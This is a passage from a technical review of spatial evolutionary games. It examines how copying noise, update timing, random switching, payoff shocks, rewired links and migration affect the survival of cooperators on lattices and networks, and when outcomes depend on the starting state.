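The change depends on players collecting from all their groups. Flores and colleagues also simulated a version in which players collect only from the group centred on themselves, so diagonal neighbours no longer matter. At K = 0.001, cooperators on the square lattice died out whenever r was below the group size. On the kagome lattice, the triangular lattice and the square lattice with eight neighbours, they survived until r fell to half the group size. *Heterogeneous contributions can jeopardize cooperation in the Public Goods Game* reports a best noise level of about 0.25 for this version of the game.

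The results agree with those for the prisoner's dilemma because only the order of payoffs matters without noise, and the two games can produce the same order. With four neighbours and r between 2.5 and 5, a cooperator in this game earns more than a neighbouring defector exactly when it has more cooperating neighbours than the defector has. The simplified prisoner's dilemma with b between 1 and 3/2 gives the same order in every case. At K = 0 the two games are therefore the same process, so the same networks should sustain cooperation in both.

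On random networks, recent work does not fit this. Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026), in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, replaced simulation with equations for the shares of cooperators and defectors who have 0, 1, 2 or more cooperating neighbours. They applied them to the own-group game on random regular graphs. With four neighbours, the equations give three exact results:

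- Without noise, the outcome can change only where 5/r is a whole number, that is, at r = 5, 2.5, 5/3 and so on.
- Cooperators cannot survive at any K if r is below 5/3.
- At very high noise the two strategies cannot coexist, and cooperators take over if r is above 5 and die out if it is below.

When the equations are solved numerically, cooperators survive at K = 0 from r = 2.5 upwards, and this threshold rises towards 5 as noise increases. Takiguchi and Nemoto's simulations agree at K = 0. Zero noise would then be best for cooperation on a network with almost no triangles, even though each player collects from only one group. But the equivalence with the prisoner's dilemma implies that cooperators should also survive on this network at K = 0 for b up to 3/2, which conflicts with Vukov and colleagues' finding that the critical temptation on such a network falls to 1.

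The length and size of the simulations may explain the conflict. Takiguchi and Nemoto used 100,000 players and 5,000 generations at these values of r. Vukov and colleagues used up to 4 million players and a million generations, and they reported that results at low K depend on the size of the network. The new equations are also a local approximation, and such approximations can overestimate the critical temptation on random networks at low noise. Takiguchi and Nemoto's simulations show a sharp bend in the boundary at low K near r = 4, which the equations do not reproduce. It is therefore still unclear whether the conjecture holds for the own-group game on random networks.

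For the game in which all groups give payoffs, Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó reported that cooperators take over at K = 0 when r is between 25/4 and 25/3. Using the equations, Takiguchi and Nemoto find instead that single defectors survive there, wandering across the network like the gangs that Szabó and Tőke described. These defectors merge when they meet, and their number falls in inverse proportion to time until only one is left.

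### Copying a neighbour or imposing on one

In most of these models, the player whose turn it is may copy a neighbour's strategy. Wu and Holme compared this with a rule under which the player tries to impose its own strategy on a neighbour. The probability of success follows the same Fermi formula, with the two payoffs exchanged. Copying led to more cooperation on all three lattices they tried (square with four neighbours, square with eight neighbours, and kagome). It also gave a higher critical temptation and, on the square lattice with four neighbours, let cooperators survive over a wider range of noise levels.

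They trace the difference to ragged fronts. Suppose a defector on the square lattice touches two cooperators, one earning 3 and the other 1. Under copying, the defector picks each cooperator with probability 1/4, so it converts in one round with probability (w₁ + w₂)/4, where w₁ and w₂ are the Fermi probabilities for the two cooperators. Under imposing, both cooperators may target the defector in the same round, and a second success has no further effect, which lowers the probability by w₁w₂/16. On a straight front, the defector touches only one cooperator, so the two rules give the same probability.

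The effect is small in this example, with chances of 0.248 and 0.246 at b = 1.02 and K = 0.3. It also depends on how Wu and Holme scheduled the moves. In each round, every player took exactly one turn, in random order, so under copying each player revised once per round, whereas under imposing a player could be the target several times or not at all. In the simulations of Szabó and colleagues, the computer instead draws a player and then a neighbour independently at every step. If all players have the same number of neighbours, each ordered pair of neighbours is then equally likely to be drawn, and copying and imposing are the same process. Szolnoki and colleagues used imposing in their public goods game, but they also drew players independently, so their results are comparable with those for copying.

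Whether players copy a neighbour's strategy or impose their own matters more when some players have many more neighbours than others. Players who copy often pick a player with many neighbours as their model, so its strategy spreads easily. If players impose their strategies instead, that same player is often the target and has to change its strategy more frequently.

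## Do other kinds of randomness have the same effect?

A moderate K helps cooperators on the four-neighbour lattice because it makes players respond less reliably to small payoff differences while still responding to large ones. Randomness can also affect when players revise their strategies, whether they look at their neighbours, what they earn and their positions on the lattice. Some of these kinds work much like K, but others destroy the straight fronts that spread cooperation when the temptation b is high. The same randomness can eliminate cooperation at one value of b and do little harm at another.

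### Random timing

In 1993, Huberman and Glance repeated one of Nowak and May's simulations, but had players revise their strategies one at a time instead of all at once. Both versions started with one defector in the middle of a 99 by 99 lattice of cooperators, and players copied their best neighbour without error. When all players revised at once, defection spread in a symmetrical, ever-changing pattern in which both strategies persisted. When they revised one at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations, so defection advanced by at least about one place every two generations. One-at-a-time revision had the same outcome from every starting grid with at least one defector.

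Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 that this result holds only for some payoffs. According to the summary of their reply in Saif and Gade's *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* (2009), cooperation also survives one-at-a-time revision at some values of the temptation payoff b, and synchronous and one-at-a-time revision lead to different outcomes when b is between 1.8 and 2.0. Nowak and colleagues also defended synchronous updating as realistic for species that interact first and reproduce afterwards, whereas Huberman and Glance had human societies in mind.

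The payoffs at a straight front explain why the disagreement begins at 1.8. In these simulations, with eight neighbours and the game against oneself, a straight front of cooperators advances up to b = 2 if everyone revises at once. If players revise one at a time, a single defector turns first, and the payoffs at b = 1.85 become:

```
D 5.55   D 7.4   C 4   D 7.4   D 5.55
C 6      C 7     C 7   C 7     C 6
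C 9      C 9     C 9   C 9     C 9
```

The defectors beside the new cooperator now exploit four cooperators instead of three. They earn 7.4, while their highest-earning cooperating neighbour earns 7, so they keep defecting. The new cooperator's highest-earning neighbour is also a defector earning 7.4, so it returns to defection when it next revises. The row can fill only if 4b < 7, that is, if b < 7/4.

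Defectors can expand without coordination. When b is above 9/5, a defector at a corner that sticks out into a region of cooperators earns more than any cooperator can, so its neighbours copy it. The first cooperator to copy it then has five to seven cooperating neighbours and earns at least as much as the corner defector did, so defection spreads further.

| Range of b | Straight front of cooperators, all revise at once | Straight front of cooperators, one at a time | Corners of defector regions |
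|---|---|---|---|
| below 7/4 | advances | advances | do not grow |
| 7/4 to 9/5 | advances | stalls | do not grow |
| 9/5 to 2 | advances | stalls | grow |

Huberman and Glance were therefore right about temptations between 1.8 and 2, the range that contains Nowak and May's best-known patterns. At lower temptations, cooperation does not depend on all players updating at the same time, as Nowak and colleagues argued.

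In a survey of many games, Hauert found that the timing of updates made almost no difference to his results, but he varied the payoffs in steps of 0.2 and left out each player's game against itself. Without that game, both strategies expand under synchronous updating only when b is between 1.6 and 1.67, a range that steps of 0.2 can easily miss.

### How many players have to be out of step

Saif and Gade also simulated partly synchronized populations, in which each player imitates its best neighbour with probability p in each round and otherwise keeps its strategy. At b = 1.83, cooperators died out unless p was above about 0.9. Mukherji, Rajan and Slagle had made a similar point in the original dispute in 1996. *Robustness and fragility* reports their finding that, at b = 1.85, cooperation disappears if about 15% of players fail to revise their strategies with the rest.

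If all the defectors along a front switch to cooperation except one, that one can spread defection into the region behind the front. It now has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5b, or 9.15 at b = 1.83. No cooperator earns more than 9, so its neighbours copy it. With p = 0.9, the chance that a given defector fails to switch while the players on both sides of it do is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 8%. A front 100 players long would produce about eight such defectors every generation.

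As p falls below a threshold, the share of cooperators drops abruptly from a substantial level to zero, whereas under the Fermi rule it shrinks gradually towards zero as b rises. Just below the threshold, cooperators and defectors coexist for a very long time before the cooperators suddenly collapse, and this time grows steeply as p approaches the threshold. Saif and Gade discarded a million rounds before measuring on a 100 by 100 grid. Their rougher map covering all values of b used a 60 by 60 grid and discarded only 1,000 rounds, so it may count as permanent some mixtures in which cooperation would eventually collapse.

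Using old information can partly offset the loss of cooperation that occurs when players don't all update at the same time. When Huberman and Glance let players revise their strategies one at a time but judge their neighbours by past scores, cooperation rose with the age of those scores.

### When staggered timing helps

In all of these simulations, players always copy the best neighbour. In *The Influence of Asynchronous Dynamics in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2008), Grilo and Correia varied how strongly payoffs affect whom players copy. Each player chooses from itself and its neighbours, with probability proportional to each one's payoff raised to a power d, and adopts the chosen player's strategy. At d = 1, payoffs affect the choice only mildly. As d grows, the rule approaches imitate-the-best.

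Grilo and Correia simulated 2,500 players on grids with eight neighbours, on grids with some links rewired at random, and on networks in which a few players have very many links. They varied b from 1 to 2 and the share of players revising in each round from 10% to 100%. In most simulations, cooperation was higher when fewer players revised together. It was lower only at large d, when players almost always picked the best neighbour. This fits the calculation for straight fronts. Imprecise copying makes a front ragged even when everyone revises together, so there is no straight front for staggered revision to disrupt. This explains why staggered revision does no harm, but not why it raises cooperation. The result for "most simulations" also covers all the networks and payoffs they chose, and many of those networks are not lattices.

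They also tested whether the timing had to be random. Each player revised on a fixed timetable, every second, fifth or tenth round, with different players starting at different rounds. The results nearly matched those with random timing and were much further from those with simultaneous revision. The change in cooperation therefore comes from neighbours revising at different times, whether or not the timing is random.

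The effect of timing also depends on the game. In the snowdrift game, a player who cooperates with a defector still earns more than one who defects against a defector, so cooperators survive even in a well-mixed population. In the version on the teaching site EvoLudo, each player cooperates with a probability that evolves. If all players revise their strategies at once, the lattice lowers the average probability to about 10% at payoffs where a well-mixed population sustains 30%. If they revise one at a time, the lattice raises it above the well-mixed level.

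### Random switching

Mukherji and colleagues also added errors in strategy to Nowak and May's model, and *Robustness and fragility*, a textbook chapter by Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, repeats this test. On an 81 by 81 grid with b = 1.85, all players update their strategies at once, and each plays against itself as well as its neighbors. The switching rate is the probability that a player picks C or D at random instead of copying the highest-scoring player in its neighborhood.

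| Switching rate | Share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 32% |
| 0.04 | about 15% |
| 0.05 | about 3% |

At a rate of 0.05, random choices alone keep 2.5% of the players cooperating, so nearly all cooperation by imitation has gone.

At b = 1.85, a player who switches to defection inside a region of cooperators starts a block of defectors that keeps growing, to 9 players after one generation and 25 after two. In a 10 by 10 block of cooperators with a switching rate of 0.05, an average of 2.5 players become defectors at random in each generation, because half of the random choices are defection. Two generations later, each has become a hole of up to 25 players, for a total of about 62. The block gains 44 players if it advances by one row on all four sides in a generation. This comparison is crude because holes overlap and obstruct one another, but it shows why larger regions do not protect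 cooperators. The number of random defectors grows with a region's area, while the gains at its fronts grow only with its perimeter.

Very small clusters of cooperators are just as vulnerable. If players do not play against themselves, a 3 by 3 block can survive at b = 1.85 as long as nobody makes an error. With a switching rate of 0.01, each player in the block defects by chance with probability 0.005 per generation. About once in 40 generations, the middle player or one of the four players in the middle of a side does so. That player then earns more than any cooperator in the block, and its neighbours copy it. In the chapter's simulations, clusters of this kind disappeared at a switching rate of 0.01.

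### Why lower temptation makes cooperation more robust

At b = 1.3, cooperation in the same model persists under all of these disturbances together. Izquierdo and colleagues set the switching rate to 0.05, let players revise one at a time, removed the game against oneself and set the payoff for mutual defection to 0.1, which makes the game a true prisoner's dilemma. Starting from 25% cooperators, more than half of the players cooperated in the long run. At b = 1.85, any one of three changes prevented cooperation from spreading: random timing, removing the game against oneself, or a payoff of 0.1 for mutual defection.

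The payoffs at the front explain the difference. A front advances if a defector in the front row has a cooperating neighbor with a higher payoff than that defector and each of the defectors beside it.

| Version | Highest-paid defector in reach | Best-paid cooperator in reach | Front |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1.85, original model | 5.55 | 6 | advances |
| b = 1.85, no game against oneself | 5.55 | 5 | stalls |
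| b = 1.85, mutual defection pays 0.1 | 6.15 | 6 | stalls |
| b = 1.85, one at a time, after one defector has converted | 7.4 | 7 | stalls |
| b = 1.3, all three changes, before any defector has converted | 4.4 | 5 | advances |
| b = 1.3, all three changes, after one defector has converted | 5.6 | 6 | advances |

At b = 1.85, cooperators lead by only 0.45, and only while the front is straight. At b = 1.3, they keep a lead even when the front is uneven and the payoffs are less favourable.

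Random switching also does less damage inside a region of cooperators at b = 1.3. A lone defector earns 10.4 and still converts neighbours, but defectors lose this advantage as they cluster. A defector with five cooperating neighbours earns 6.8, including its payoffs from other defectors, and cannot convert a cooperator who has a neighbour earning 8. Small groups of defectors therefore tend to stop growing, and moving fronts can remove them.

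### Random payoffs

Payoff noise has an effect closer to that of the noise in the Fermi rule. Szabó and Fáth report that in Perc's 2006 simulations, the share of cooperators first rose and then fell as he made the random part of the payoffs larger, and the curves closely resembled those for varying K at a fixed temptation. Physicists use the term coherence resonance when a system responds most strongly to an intermediate amount of noise without a periodic signal driving it.

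A calculation for the step in a front, with four neighbours and b = 1.03, shows why the two kinds of noise can have the same effect. Suppose a player copies a randomly drawn neighbour whenever that neighbour seems to earn more, and each player's total payoff includes an independent error drawn uniformly from −σ to σ. If one player really earns Δ more than the other, the comparison is wrong with probability (2σ − Δ)²/8σ² when Δ is below 2σ, and never when it is above. At the step, the defectors' smallest lead is 0.06, and the cooperators' leads are close to 1. A positive balance in the last column again means that the step moves forward more often than back.

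| σ | Chance of misjudging a gap of 0.06 | Chance of misjudging a gap of 0.97 | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.245 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.442 | 0.0005 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.470 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.485 | 0.29 | 0.39 |

The balance is highest near σ = 0.5, where the outcome is almost random for the small gap but still clear for the large one. As with K, this calculation covers only one configuration. Perc's noise was also set up differently, so his peak need not be near 0.5.

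Deterministic payoff fluctuations can also promote cooperation. *Chaos promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (2006) varied payoffs according to the Lorenz equations, a deterministic system whose behaviour is practically unpredictable. It found that variations of a suitable size let cooperation thrive over a wide range of payoffs at which everyone would otherwise defect.

In two other studies, the randomness is in the interaction itself. Zhu and Wei (2014) let each pair of neighbours play only with a certain probability, which differs between pairs (*Stochastic Heterogeneous Interaction Promotes Cooperation in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*). This raised cooperation markedly on the four-neighbour lattice, and also raised it with eight neighbours and on a network where some players have many links. Tanimoto (2016) compared players who sometimes make the wrong move with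 players who use a noisy version of the payoffs (*Enhancement of cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma with a coherence-resonance effect*). He attributed the gain in cooperation to randomness at the boundary between cooperators and defectors. A wrong move differs from a random switch of strategy because the player's strategy stays the same and neighbours cannot copy the mistake.

### Shocks that everyone shares

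*Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* studies payoff shocks that hit everyone at once, such as a bad harvest, in a well-mixed population. At each step of its main model, a randomly chosen player copies a role model. Each player's chance of being the role model is proportional to its fitness, which rises exponentially with its payoff.

If x is the share of cooperators and s the strength of selection, the share changes according to

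dx/dt = s x(1 − x) [π_C − π_D + (½ − x)(σ_C − σ_D)²]

Here π_C and π_D are the average payoffs of the two strategies without shocks, and σ_C and σ_D measure how strongly the shocks affect each of them. The last term is positive when cooperators are a minority and negative when they are a majority, so it favours the rarer strategy. It is zero if the shocks change all payoffs by the same amount.

This advantage arises because good days help a rare strategy more than bad days hurt it. Suppose 10% of players cooperate and have the same fitness as defectors on average, but are twice as fit on good days and half as fit on bad days. The probability that a cooperator is the role model rises from 10% to 18.2% on a good day, a gain of 8.2 points, but falls only to 5.3% on a bad day, a loss of 4.7 points. If 90% of players cooperated, the figures would be reversed, and defectors would benefit.

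One of the paper's examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn 0, a defector earns 8 against a cooperator, and the cooperator then loses 1. The size of each shock is proportional to the payoff it affects, with a factor k. The equation then gives

dx/dt = s x(1 − x)(1 + 6x) [k²(½ − x)(1 + 6x) − 1]

The product (½ − x)(1 + 6x) is ½ at x = 0 and reaches its maximum of 2/3 at x = 1/6. Cooperators therefore die out whatever their initial share if k² is below 3/2. If k² is between 3/2 and 2, they persist if there are enough of them at the start, and if it is above 2, they can always recover from very small numbers. Even then they remain a minority, because the product is zero or negative when x is ½ or more. At k = 2, their share settles at about 43%.

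The shocks have to be very large in this example. Their standard deviation is k/√s times the average payoff. At s = 0.1, the value in the paper's simulations, coexistence becomes possible when the standard deviation is about 3.9 times the average payoff. With stronger selection, smaller shocks are enough.

The paper found this effect under three rules in which fitness determines who reproduces or serves as a model, but not under pairwise comparison, the family of rules that includes the Fermi rule. Under pairwise comparison, a player compares itself with a single neighbour, and a good shock for cooperators raises its chance of copying a cooperator by as much as a bad shock lowers it. In the example with 10% cooperators, the Fermi rule would raise or lower their expected share by the same 3 percentage points, so the shocks would cancel out.

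Shared shocks thus help cooperators in a different way from the independent payoff noise in Perc's model. Independent errors can change which strategy is copied when payoffs are nearly equal at the boundary between cooperators and defectors, even if each player compares itself with only one neighbour. Shared shocks can help without such a boundary, but their effect depends on the copying rule. On a lattice, cooperators might also advance on days when the temptation to defect is low, but we cannot tell from the well-mixed model whether they would keep those gains.

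### Random links

Randomness in the network can combine with randomness in copying. In *Randomness enhances cooperation* (2007), Ren, Wang and Qi placed 1,000 players on a ring, each linked to its six nearest neighbours. They then swapped the ends of pairs of links, so that some players had distant neighbours but each player still had six neighbours. Players used the Fermi rule at a noise level of 0.08, and all updated their strategies at the same time.

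When b was below 1.04, cooperators did best on the regular ring, and their share fell with every increase in the number of swapped links. When b was above 1.04, cooperators nearly died out both on the regular ring and on a fully random network, but survived when about 20% of the links had been swapped. In Ren and colleagues' explanation, most neighbours are still linked to each other at this level, so cooperators can cluster, and a few long-distance links let cooperation spread beyond its own part of the ring.

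More copying noise narrowed the range of b in which swapped links helped. At b = 1.08, cooperation was highest when both the share of swapped links and the copying noise were moderate, so neither kind of randomness could replace the other. The peak also depended on everyone having the same number of links. When Ren and colleagues rewired links so that some players had more neighbours than others, cooperation rose and then levelled off at about 20%. With only 1,000 players, chance can eliminate a small group of cooperators, so the exact limits would probably shift on a larger ring.

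### Random moves

Players can also change their position. In 2009, Dirk Helbing and Wenjian Yu simulated a half-empty grid on which players interact with up to four neighbours. A defector earns 1.3 against a cooperator, and two defectors earn 0.1 each. Before a player imitates its highest-earning neighbour, it moves to the nearby empty place where it would earn most with its current strategy.

The model then included two kinds of noise. Some players reset their strategy at random, nearly always to defection, and some moved to a random empty place regardless of what they would earn there. When players could only imitate or only move, this noise broke up the clusters of cooperators. When players could do both, most of the population ended up cooperating, even if everyone defected at the start.

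Random resets produce a few cooperators, who earn nothing while defectors surround them. After a long time, some of them happen to form a cluster large enough to earn more than the defectors around it. Other cooperators then move towards the cluster, and defectors at its edge imitate its members. Defectors move towards it too, but they earn little from each other once they crowd around its border. A cluster that loses members to a defector can also re-form elsewhere, because cooperators can leave bad places, unlike players fixed to a lattice.

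Migration helps only if it is directed in this way. If players moved at random, they would keep changing neighbours, and the population would become more like a well-mixed one, in which cooperators who rely on copying die out at any K. Random resets destroyed cooperation in Nowak and May's model at b = 1.85, but in Helbing and Yu's model they create the first cooperators, whom movement then protects. At the temptation of 1.3 used in these simulations, the fixed eight-neighbour grid can also sustain cooperation despite 5% random switching, so the simulations do not show that migration would rescue cooperation at much higher temptations.

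### Comparison by kind of noise

Researchers tested these kinds of randomness on different networks and with different copying rules, so each range of b in the table applies only to the set-up in its row.

| Kind of randomness | Set-up and payoffs | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Copying errors under the Fermi rule | four neighbours, b from 1 to 1.078 | highest at a moderate K |
| One-at-a-time revision, exact copying | eight neighbours and self, b from 1.8 to 2 | cooperators die out |
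| One-at-a-time revision, exact copying | eight neighbours and self, b below 7/4 | fronts of cooperators still advance |
| Staggered revision, imprecise copying | several networks, b from 1 to 2 | usually higher |
| Random switching at a rate of 0.05 | eight neighbours and self, b = 1.85 | falls from 32% to 3% |
| Random switching at a rate of 0.05 | eight neighbours, b = 1.3 | more than half still cooperate |
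| Random payoffs in the spatial game | very low K | highest at a moderate amount |
| Shocks shared by everyone | well-mixed population, copying in proportion to fitness | cooperators can persist if shocks are large |
| Shocks shared by everyone | well-mixed population, pairwise comparison | none |
| Randomly swapped links | ring with six neighbours, b below 1.04 | lower |
| Randomly swapped links | ring with six neighbours, b somewhat above 1.04 | highest at about 20% swapped |
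| Random resets and moves, with migration to better places | half-empty grid, temptation 1.3 | most players cooperate |

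## Does noise free the outcome from the starting state?

When players copy without error and all revise at once, the starting grid determines everything that follows. Many grids freeze early, but others keep changing for a very long time. *Evolutionary games and spatial periodicity* (2022) followed grids of only 30 by 30 players at b between 1.8 and 2, and they took one to ten million generations to enter a repeating cycle. In the prisoner's dilemma, noisy copying removes most of this dependence on the starting grid. On large lattices under the Fermi rule, simulations reach the same share of cooperators from every start in which both strategies are common. The start can matter again on a small grid, in a short run or at an extremely high K.

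### Why the start stops mattering

Under the Fermi rule, groups of defectors wander randomly. Szabó and Tőke concluded that this motion makes the steady share of cooperators independent of the starting state.

In the range where both strategies survive, movement alone does not explain why the share always returns to the same level. The number of groups must also correct itself. Take scattered colonies of cooperators, and let n be their number relative to its steady level. A colony with free space around it splits slightly more often than it vanishes, while crowded colonies run into each other and merge. The simplest equation with these two features is

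dn/dt = a·n(1 − n)

where a is the rate at which an isolated colony multiplies. Any start above zero leads to n = 1. With a = 0.01 per generation, a population that starts at a tenth of the steady level reaches 94% of it after 500 generations and 99.96% after 1,000. The equation leaves out the positions of the colonies, but it shows why starts with many and few colonies converge, and why convergence slows near the critical temptation, where a approaches zero.

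Cooperators also have to survive the first generations. If there are too few of them at the start, their survival depends on chance, as it does under error-free copying. The claim therefore requires both strategies to be common at the start. On an infinite lattice, any starting share above zero would be enough.

In a stag hunt, by contrast, where two conventions are each stable, randomness in copying increased the influence of the starting state. Roca and colleagues started eight-neighbour lattices with one third, one half or two thirds cooperators. The payoffs at which cooperators took over shifted with the initial share under the replicator rule, where copying is probabilistic, but not under error-free copying. With error-free copying, a single cluster of six cooperators can be enough to convert the whole grid, and nearly every random start contains one. With probabilistic copying, no small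 cluster is sure to grow, so the number of cooperators in each neighbourhood at the start matters more.

### Small grids and short runs

Without random switching, every finite grid eventually ends up all-C or all-D. Szolnoki and colleagues note that small grids get there quickly, even at payoffs where a mixture would last on a large grid.

By a rough calculation, a larger grid is far less likely to lose all its cooperators. Suppose an isolated patch of 40 by 40 players has a 50% chance of losing all its cooperators within some period. A grid of 400 by 400 contains 100 such patches. If they were independent, the probability that all of them lost their cooperators in that period would be 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. In practice, patches that lose their cooperators also regain them from their neighbours.

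A run can also be too short for the grid to settle. Hauert ran grids of 51 by 51 players for only 48 generations, so that influence could not travel around the joined edges. Roca and colleagues found that grids of this size need well over 1,000 generations to settle under random copying rules. They argue that effects of grid size should be detected by using a larger grid, because a shorter run only adds another error.

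With more than two strategies, a simulation can end in the wrong state even on a grid that seems large. *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* (2011) simulated cooperators, defectors and players who pay into a fund for punishing defectors. On a grid of 390 by 390, a random start ended with punishers only. A start with large regions of each strategy, and every kind of border between them, led to a lasting mixture in which the three strategies replace one another in a cycle. When the two outcomes were placed side by side on one grid, the mixture displaced the punishers. At these payoffs, a random start led reliably to the mixture only on grids more than 1,500 players wide. On the smaller grid, one of the strategies probably died out before the mixture could form.

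### When copying ignores payoffs

As the noise K becomes very large, payoffs stop affecting who is copied, and the lattice game becomes the voter model, the same process by which one noise level replaces the others once cooperators have died out. A strategy's chance of taking over then equals its initial share.

The number of cooperators changes only when a cooperator and a defector are neighbours and one copies the other. Each is equally likely to copy the other, so the number is as likely to rise by one as to fall by one, and its expected value stays constant. It ends at either N, the size of the population, or 0. If it started at n, the chance of ending at N must therefore be n/N.

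A ring of four players, each with two neighbours, shows how this limit appears as K grows. Let b = 1.05, and let the cooperators stand next to each other. When there is one cooperator, it earns 0 and the defectors beside it earn 1.05. When there are two, each earns 1 and each defector 1.05. When there are three, the two beside the defector earn 1 and the defector earns 2.1. Under the Fermi rule, the odds that the next change adds a cooperator are exp(−1.05/K), exp(−0.05/K) and exp(−1.1/K) to 1 in these three states. These odds give the chance that the ring ends up all-C:

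| K | 1 cooperator at the start | 2 cooperators | 3 cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4% | 5% | 11% |
| 1 | 6% | 24% | 43% |
| 10 | 22% | 47% | 72% |
| 100 | 24.7% | 49.7% | 74.7% |
| unlimited | 25% | 50% | 75% |

At K = 10, the outcome on this ring already depends almost entirely on the starting state. In a large population, payoffs still determine the outcome at the same K, because the tiny bias they create adds up over many steps. If we treat neighbours as random draws from the population, the bias against cooperators stops mattering only when K is much larger than 2N(b − 1). For a million players at b = 1.05, 2N(b − 1) is 100,000, while the highest payoff a player can earn is 4.2. At K = 10 or 100, defectors would take over such a lattice from practically any mixed start.

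The slow, logarithmic growth of patches in the voter model occurs only in two dimensions. According to the theory that Szolnoki and colleagues summarize for very large populations, patches on a line grow faster, as a power of time, but in three or more dimensions no large patches form and the population stays mixed.

### Random switching and long waits

If players occasionally switch strategies at random, even a small grid eventually loses its dependence on the starting state. *Robustness and fragility* makes this argument for Nowak and May's model with random switching. Any arrangement of players can turn into any other, because there is always some chance that every player randomly picks exactly the strategy required. The process is therefore an irreducible, aperiodic Markov chain, also called ergodic, and the fraction of time it spends in each arrangement approaches a value that does not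 depend on the start.

The theorem does not limit how long this takes. At low switching rates, the chapter reports two regimes, one in which nearly everyone defects and one in which the strategies coexist. Runs tend to enter the first if they start with few cooperators and the second if they start with many. Either regime can turn into the other, but this can take an extremely long time. The 15% of cooperators at a switching rate of 0.04 is the average within the coexistence regime, so a run that started with few cooperators could have a much lower percentage for a long time.

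The payoffs give an idea of the wait. At b = 1.85, with eight neighbours and the game against oneself, a square of four cooperators among defectors can grow, because each member earns 4 and no defector beside it earns more than 3.7. Smaller groups disappear. In the mostly-defecting regime, such a square appears when four neighbouring players happen to pick C in the same generation. If the switching rate is ε, each does so with probability ε/2, which gives these average waits for the first square:

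| Switching rate | 81 by 81 players | 1,000 by 1,000 players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 950 generations | 6 generations |
| 0.01 | 240,000 generations | 1,600 generations |
| 0.001 | 2.4 billion generations | 16 million generations |

The real waits are longer because further random switches can destroy a square before it grows into a lasting population. A larger grid shortens the wait because it has more places where a square can form. It also lengthens the wait for a return to the mostly-defecting regime, which requires cooperators to fail everywhere at about the same time. When random switches are rare, a simulation on a small grid therefore mostly shows the regime in which it started.

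In *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025) simulated cooperators, defectors and two kinds of punishers under the Fermi rule at K = 0.1. They compared random starts with patchy ones, in which each 20 by 20 block of players shared a strategy. On 1,200 by 1,200 grids, the two kinds of start still gave measurably different shares of the strategies after 100,000 generations, across 30 runs.

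Lee and colleagues suggest that the clear borders in a patchy start stabilize mixtures of strategies that chance would eliminate after a random start. Their standard set-up includes random switching with a probability of one in a million per revision, or about 144,000 switches in a run of this size. If the patchy runs included it too, the difference between the starts cannot be permanent, and 100,000 generations were too few for it to disappear. They chose random starts with rare switching as the most reliable method, but in the 2011 study a random start on too small a grid gave the wrong result. Agreement between several kinds of start is better evidence than either method alone.

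### What mathematicians have proved

Szabó and Fáth show that the starting state cannot matter in the long run if players choose strategies by smoothed best response instead of copying and the game has a potential. A potential is a function V of the whole arrangement that, when a player switches strategy, changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. The long-run probability of an arrangement s is then proportional to exp(V(s)/K), which does not depend on the initial arrangement. In the simplified prisoner's dilemma, V is b − 1 times the number of neighbouring pairs that include a defector. V differs from the total payoff, which usually falls when players defect. The proof does not apply to the Fermi rule for copying, because copying has absorbing states.

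Foxall and Lanchier (2016), in *Evolutionary games on the lattice*, proved results for a model in which the timing is random but the choice of strategy is random only in ties. Players on an infinite lattice revise one at a time at random moments. Each copies its highest-earning neighbour, tossing a coin if there is a tie. Unlike the imitate-the-best rule, this rule ignores the player's own payoff, so a defector can copy a cooperator who earns less than it does. Each player initially cooperates with the same probability, which can be any value strictly between 0 and 1.

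Their most general theorem covers games in which mutual cooperation pays more than a defector can get from one neighbour. In the simplified game this means b < 1, which is a stag hunt. Cooperators then cannot die out. A cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate earns the highest possible payoff, so its neighbours keep copying cooperators and the group is permanent. A random start on an infinite lattice always contains such groups. With eight neighbours, cooperators take over the lattice if b < 7/8, because even a cooperator with one defecting neighbour earns 7, more than the maximum of 8b that a defector can earn.

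To prove that the groups fill the lattice, Foxall and Lanchier compared them with bootstrap percolation, in which a filled site stays filled and an empty site fills once it has a filled neighbour along each axis of the lattice, for example one to the left or right and one above or below. Earlier work had shown that this process fills an infinite lattice from any initial share of filled sites, however small. The lattice must be infinite, because a random start with 10% cooperators on a grid of a million players almost never contains even one complete group of nine.

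This theorem does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma, for which Foxall and Lanchier obtained results only on a line where each player has two neighbours. There the outcome depends on the payoffs T, R, P and S:

- If T + P < 2R, the line freezes with both strategies present.
- If T + P > 2R and 2P > R + S, defectors take over.
- If T + P > 2R and 2P < R + S, there is no proof. Their conjecture for this case implies that defectors take over.

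The simplified game with b between 1 and 2 falls under the first condition, but its frozen state still depends on the start. If a lone defector among cooperators revises before its two neighbours, it copies a cooperator and disappears. If a neighbour revises first, it compares the defector's payoff of 2b with the 2 earned by the cooperator on its other side, and it defects. The two defectors then form a permanent pair, because each sees the other earning b and a cooperator earning 1. All three players are equally likely to revise first, so a lone defector leaves a pair two times in three. When defectors are rare, their final share is therefore about 4/3 of their initial share, so 1% becomes 1.3% and 3% becomes about 4%.

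Random timing alone therefore does not make the outcome independent of the starting state. Under the Fermi rule, the boundaries between the two strategies on this line keep moving, on average in the defectors' favour, and defectors take over a long line from any mixed start.

### From one shared strategy to a stable spread

Noise can also change the kind of end state a population reaches. In *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (Russell, Nugent and Bara, 2026), each player has a probability x of cooperating instead of a fixed strategy. Players move their x towards those of the players they are linked to, and faster towards players who earn more. Links between cooperative players quickly strengthen. The model has no lattice, and its equations describe a very large population.

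Without noise, Russell and colleagues proved that the whole population converges on a single value of x, which depends on the start. Their simplest case has a share w of full cooperators at the start and defectors otherwise. If payoffs have no influence on imitation, everyone ends at

x = √(w(1 + w)/2)

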